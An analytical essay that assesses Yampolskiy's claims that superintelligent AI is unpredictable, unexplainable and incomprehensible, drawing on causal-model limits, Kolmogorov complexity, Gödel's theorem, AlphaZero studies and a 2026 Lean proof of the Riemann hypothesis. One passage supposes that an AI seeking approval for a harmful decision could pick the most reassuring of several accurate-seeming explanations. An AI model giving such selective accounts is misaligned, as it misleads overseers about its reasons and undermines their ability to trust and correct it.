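Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the existing data equally well. In one, B would succeed with 80% of the new patients and A with 20%. In the other, B would succeed with 40% and A with 80%. The AI will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second, and its past behaviour does not reveal which.

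They measure the AI's preference by the success rate it expects from B minus the rate it expects from A, which could be anything from −1 to 1. The data narrow this only to between −0.4 and 0.8. Observers could rule out A only if the lower limit were above zero. In this case, the lower limit is the share of B patients who had the reading and recovered (0.4), plus the share of A patients who had it and did not recover (0.2), minus 1. Since only 40% of patients have the reading, the two shares can never add up to more than 0.8, so no trial results could have ruled out either treatment. That would require a reading shared by more than half the patients.

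Observers can predict the AI's decisions better if they watch it in several environments that it understands correctly. Their predictions are much worse if the AI learns that part of its environment has changed and the observers know nothing about how it changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's earlier behaviour then does not rule out any decision.

Learned goals fall in between. Suppose the AI maximises its own notion of health instead of the medical marker that its observers can see. If the observers know nothing about how the two are related, they can infer nothing about its choices in the new environment. But suppose they know that, in the familiar environment, at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the marker are also healthy by the AI's notion. The range, which was −0.4 to 0.8, then widens to −0.64 to 0.82. So prediction can still be possible with a learned goal, but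 someone has to establish how closely that goal matches the intended one.

A superintelligent observer with the same data would face the same limits, so they do not depend on a gap in intelligence. The limits apply only to observers who judge an agent by its behaviour. Someone who could read the causal model inside the system would know more, so Bellot and colleagues favour research on designing and inferring such models.

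## The arguments that a smarter agent cannot be explained or understood

Observers who could look inside an AI might predict it better, but only if they understood what they saw. Yampolskiy gives three arguments that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible, and three more that humans cannot understand some accurate explanations. The six arguments vary a lot in strength, and none of them works like his proof of unpredictability.

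### Simplify or copy

Yampolskiy's main example is a bank's AI that uses a neural network to approve or refuse a loan based on 100 facts about the applicant, such as income and debts. As with the chess program, a list of every weight would be accurate but useless as an explanation, because it would be a copy of the model. Naming only the one or two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. He thinks another AI would do no better, because it could receive a copy of the weights but would find them just as hard to explain.

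This argument counts an explanation as inaccurate if it leaves out anything that contributed to the decision, but an explanation can leave things out and still be true. Suppose for simplicity that the program adds up points for each feature and approves anyone whose total is zero or more. One applicant's income and debts together score −60, and the other 98 features can never add more than 40. "We refused you because of your income and debts" is then accurate, since nothing else in the application could have changed the result. For an applicant whose income and debts score −10, the same sentence would be misleading, because the other features could have outweighed them. So the same model can make some decisions that have short, accurate explanations and others that don't. In a real neural network the features interact, which makes it much harder to show that the features left out could not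 have changed the result.

In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy take the stricter view that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is a full record of the computation that produced it, or in their words, "I did it, because of how I did it". Many simpler accounts will fit the same decision, and a listener cannot tell which of them is true. An AI that wanted approval for a harmful decision could therefore choose the most reassuring account. They only sketch a proof, but the loan example illustrates the danger. A lender that rejected an applicant because of race could cite the applicant's debts instead, if the debts alone would have justified a refusal.

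### Decisions that cannot be compressed

Yampolskiy also treats explanation as a kind of compression. One can write any decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a long string of digits. A useful explanation must be shorter than that string but keep everything relevant to the decision. No method can shorten every string without losing information, so he concludes that some decisions have no such explanation.

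Most strings cannot be compressed much. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits, but only 2,047 strings of ten digits or fewer. So at most 2,047 of the 20-digit strings, fewer than 1 in 512, can be shortened by ten digits or more. The same 1-in-512 limit applies to strings of any greater length.

But the counting argument covers all possible strings, most of which look random, and it does not show that an AI's decisions look random too. A list of a million loan decisions takes a million digits, one for each yes or no. If the bank approved exactly the applicants whose income exceeded their debts, that rule and the applications would be enough to reconstruct the list. An AI that predicts well must have found some patterns in its data, and patterns make compression possible. There might still be too many patterns for a person to grasp, but the counting argument cannot establish whether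 there are.

Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it knows it can explain. He rejects the idea because such an AI would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, and doing so could be unsafe. This is a real drawback, though its size would vary from case to case. A bank, for example, might accept a few more bad loans so that it could explain its decisions to customers.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes the link with compression more exact by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao treats an AI as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f. By Rao's theorem, if the complexity of g is lower than that of f by more than a fixed constant, g and f must give different outputs for at least one input.

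The proof is valid, and it works without the constant. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

So the theorem follows almost directly from the definition. It does not establish how often a simpler explanation will be wrong, and one error in a trillion inputs would satisfy it. It also concerns explanations of a whole model, while the loan applicant wants to know about one decision. Rao argues that an explanation can be much simpler than the model and still be accurate if it covers only a limited range of inputs.

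The number of weights in a network gives only an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity, so the theorem does not automatically apply to a network with billions of weights. If a billion-weight network refused every applicant, a one-line program could replace it. A more realistic example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. It has millions of weights, but in principle anyone could regenerate them by running the training program again with the same random numbers. If those numbers came from a short seed, AlphaZero's Kolmogorov complexity is no more than the combined length of the seed and the training program, and together these are much shorter than the list of weights.

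AlphaZero also shows why compression is a poor model of explanation. The training program is a short, exact description of how AlphaZero plays, but nobody could learn from it why AlphaZero gave up its queen. Yampolskiy himself quotes Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado's warning that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information "but not the complexity to understand them".

### Decisions without a proof

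Yampolskiy's remaining argument for unexplainability uses Gödel's theorem. He maps an AI's decisions to conjectures about whole numbers, and explanations to proofs of those conjectures. Since some true conjectures cannot be proved, he concludes that some decisions cannot be explained.

Yampolskiy adds that the mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decision, which undermines his argument. Suppose we number a bank's loan decisions and map the 17th onto the conjecture that 17 is prime. The conjecture is easy to prove, but the proof doesn't explain why anyone got a loan. Likewise, a decision mapped onto an unprovable conjecture could still have a good explanation.

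To preserve the meaning, we would have to pair each decision with a statement about it. One candidate is "this program, given this application, answers yes". Whenever that statement is true, a step-by-step record of the computation proves it. The proof may be far too long to read, but that difficulty does not come from Gödel's theorem.

Another candidate is the statement that "yes" was the right answer, which may have no proof. Suppose an AI approves Pérez-Acle's program, which opens the safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true but unprovable in the formal system the AI uses, the AI could never prove that its decision was safe. But it would not have based the decision on a proof, so it could still explain accurately that it had tested a great many even numbers and found no exception.

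In the 2021 version of their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list both claims as not proved, and they too note that the claims equate explanations with proofs. They add that the 2019 paper does not specify what an explanation's accuracy is measured against and defines understanding only vaguely, as checking a proof.

They do accept a related theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth, who defined comprehending a system as being able to produce correct proofs about it. He showed that no agent can fully comprehend itself in this sense. Yampolskiy infers from this that an agent could not explain itself. But the theorem also applies to people, and explaining one decision does not obviously require knowing oneself completely.

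Yampolskiy doubts that people explain themselves well. He cites experiments in which patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres made up reasons for what they had just done. This is good evidence that an agent's account of itself can be wrong. But the experimenters knew the real reasons because they had set up the experiments, so the decisions could be explained.

### The limits of the human mind

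Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility begins with the idea that understanding a concept takes a minimum level of ability. He cites average scores on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, which are 163 for students aiming for mathematical sciences and 148 for those interested in history. He suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since nobody has scored that high, and that the practical limit may be much lower.

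These averages describe the people who want to study a subject, so they do not establish a threshold for understanding it. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and nobody has shown how to assign one to a concept.

Yampolskiy's comparison with children is more persuasive. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from may hear about a seed and an egg, because an answer about DNA would mean nothing to them. A superintelligence might have the same trouble explaining things to adults, and their limitation would be permanent. Still, the seed and egg explanation is roughly true, unlike a story about a stork. A listener who cannot follow the full explanation may still be able to follow a useful part of it.

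The argument from length is stronger. A proof is unsurveyable if it is too long for anyone to read and take in as a whole. Yampolskiy notes that one could rewrite any neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, which a person could read without understanding.

Even his queen sacrifice, which forces checkmate in 12 moves, could be hard to verify. The opponent replies 11 times before the mate. If each position allows only one legal reply, there is one line of play, but two replies each time give 2,048 lines (2^11) and three give 177,147. Strong players can verify many forced mates because these often consist mainly of checks, which leave few legal replies. A forced mate of the same length with fewer checks might have too many lines for them to verify.

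Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation "can't be both accurate and understandable". A forced mate in 12 is an accurate, non-trivial explanation that a strong player can understand, so this claim is false by his own standard. His definitions cover only the weaker claim that *some* decisions lack such an explanation.

His last argument draws on the theory of automata, which are simple mathematical models of computers. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, so it cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets is properly matched. It would have to count the open brackets and would eventually run out of states. A pushdown automaton can check such strings because it also has an unlimited stack for storing symbols, and more powerful machines can do things that a pushdown automaton cannot. Yampolskiy thinks people will similarly fail to understand some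 of a superintelligence's explanations.

But he concedes that, given infinite time, people would be in the same class as the machine. He also accepts that no real machine has infinite memory, and a machine with finite memory is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton too. The real difference is how much each can hold in memory. He contrasts the seven or so items in a person's short-term memory with a machine's trillion. People can reduce this enormous gap with paper, computers and colleagues, but a finite automaton can't use such aids to escape its class. The hierarchy is therefore a good analogy for the gap, but it doesn't strengthen the proof.

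### Following a move and finding it

The reasoning behind Vinge's Principle does not apply to understanding. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, but someone who understands a move after seeing it may have been unable to find it. Similarly, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes longer than checking that 83 times 97 is right. Yampolskiy grants that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, but adds that both could be beyond the smartest human.

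So a system being more intelligent than people does not necessarily mean they can't understand it, and we need experiments to find out how much they can learn from it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

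The researchers first looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's network that were stronger in the lines of play it chose than in lines it had considered and rejected. Each pattern stood for a possible concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people. Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them.

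| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle resembles Yampolskiy's queen sacrifice. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, and a few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, White would have been lost. This explanation leaves out nearly all of AlphaZero's calculation, but a club player could learn something from it.

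The study is small, and it had no comparison group that tried the second set of puzzles without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The test with the weaker network removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, so the results show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many. Finding AlphaZero's move is also weaker evidence of understanding than explaining why it works.

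There is evidence that strong chess networks do not represent the game in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. An explanation of its moves that used only familiar chess ideas would probably miss a good deal. But the finding concerns concepts people already have, whereas Schut and colleagues were trying to teach new ones.

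### A proof that nobody has understood yet

A much more extreme case came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. He published no readable paper. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

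The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Lean's users and developers had confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. They used several checkers, some written independently by outside programmers. One of these checkers accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to read the proof.

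This is close to what Yampolskiy described, a complete and accurate proof that nobody understands, though people may come to understand it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge thought was probably unnecessary. The length of the first proof found is a poor guide to the length of the shortest. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of early reactions, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

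The case also undermines the assumption that an explanation is a proof. If it were, the Lean code would be an ideal explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and everyone who ran a checker on it would understand why. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something people cannot follow should not count as a proof. Even someone who rejects that definition can accept that checking an argument is different from understanding it.

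Ten weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had insisted on this difference in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. They said that a community normally absorbs a new proof through years of talks and simplification, which ideally end in a textbook for students, and they feared that AI companies were producing results too fast for this to happen. If so, there may be proofs that people could understand but don't, because nobody has had the time.

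Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, answered the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He pointed out that some human proofs already exceed what any one mathematician can absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took decades and thousands of pages. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what AI produces. Yampolskiy's definition of incomprehensibility depends only on whether a single person can completely understand an explanation, so the classification may already count as incomprehensible, yet mathematicians still use it.

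The checkers could certify Alpöge's proof because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. People had to understand the statement, but they could let the machines check the proof. A bank that wanted to check its loan decisions in the same way would first need an equally exact statement of what makes a decision fair.
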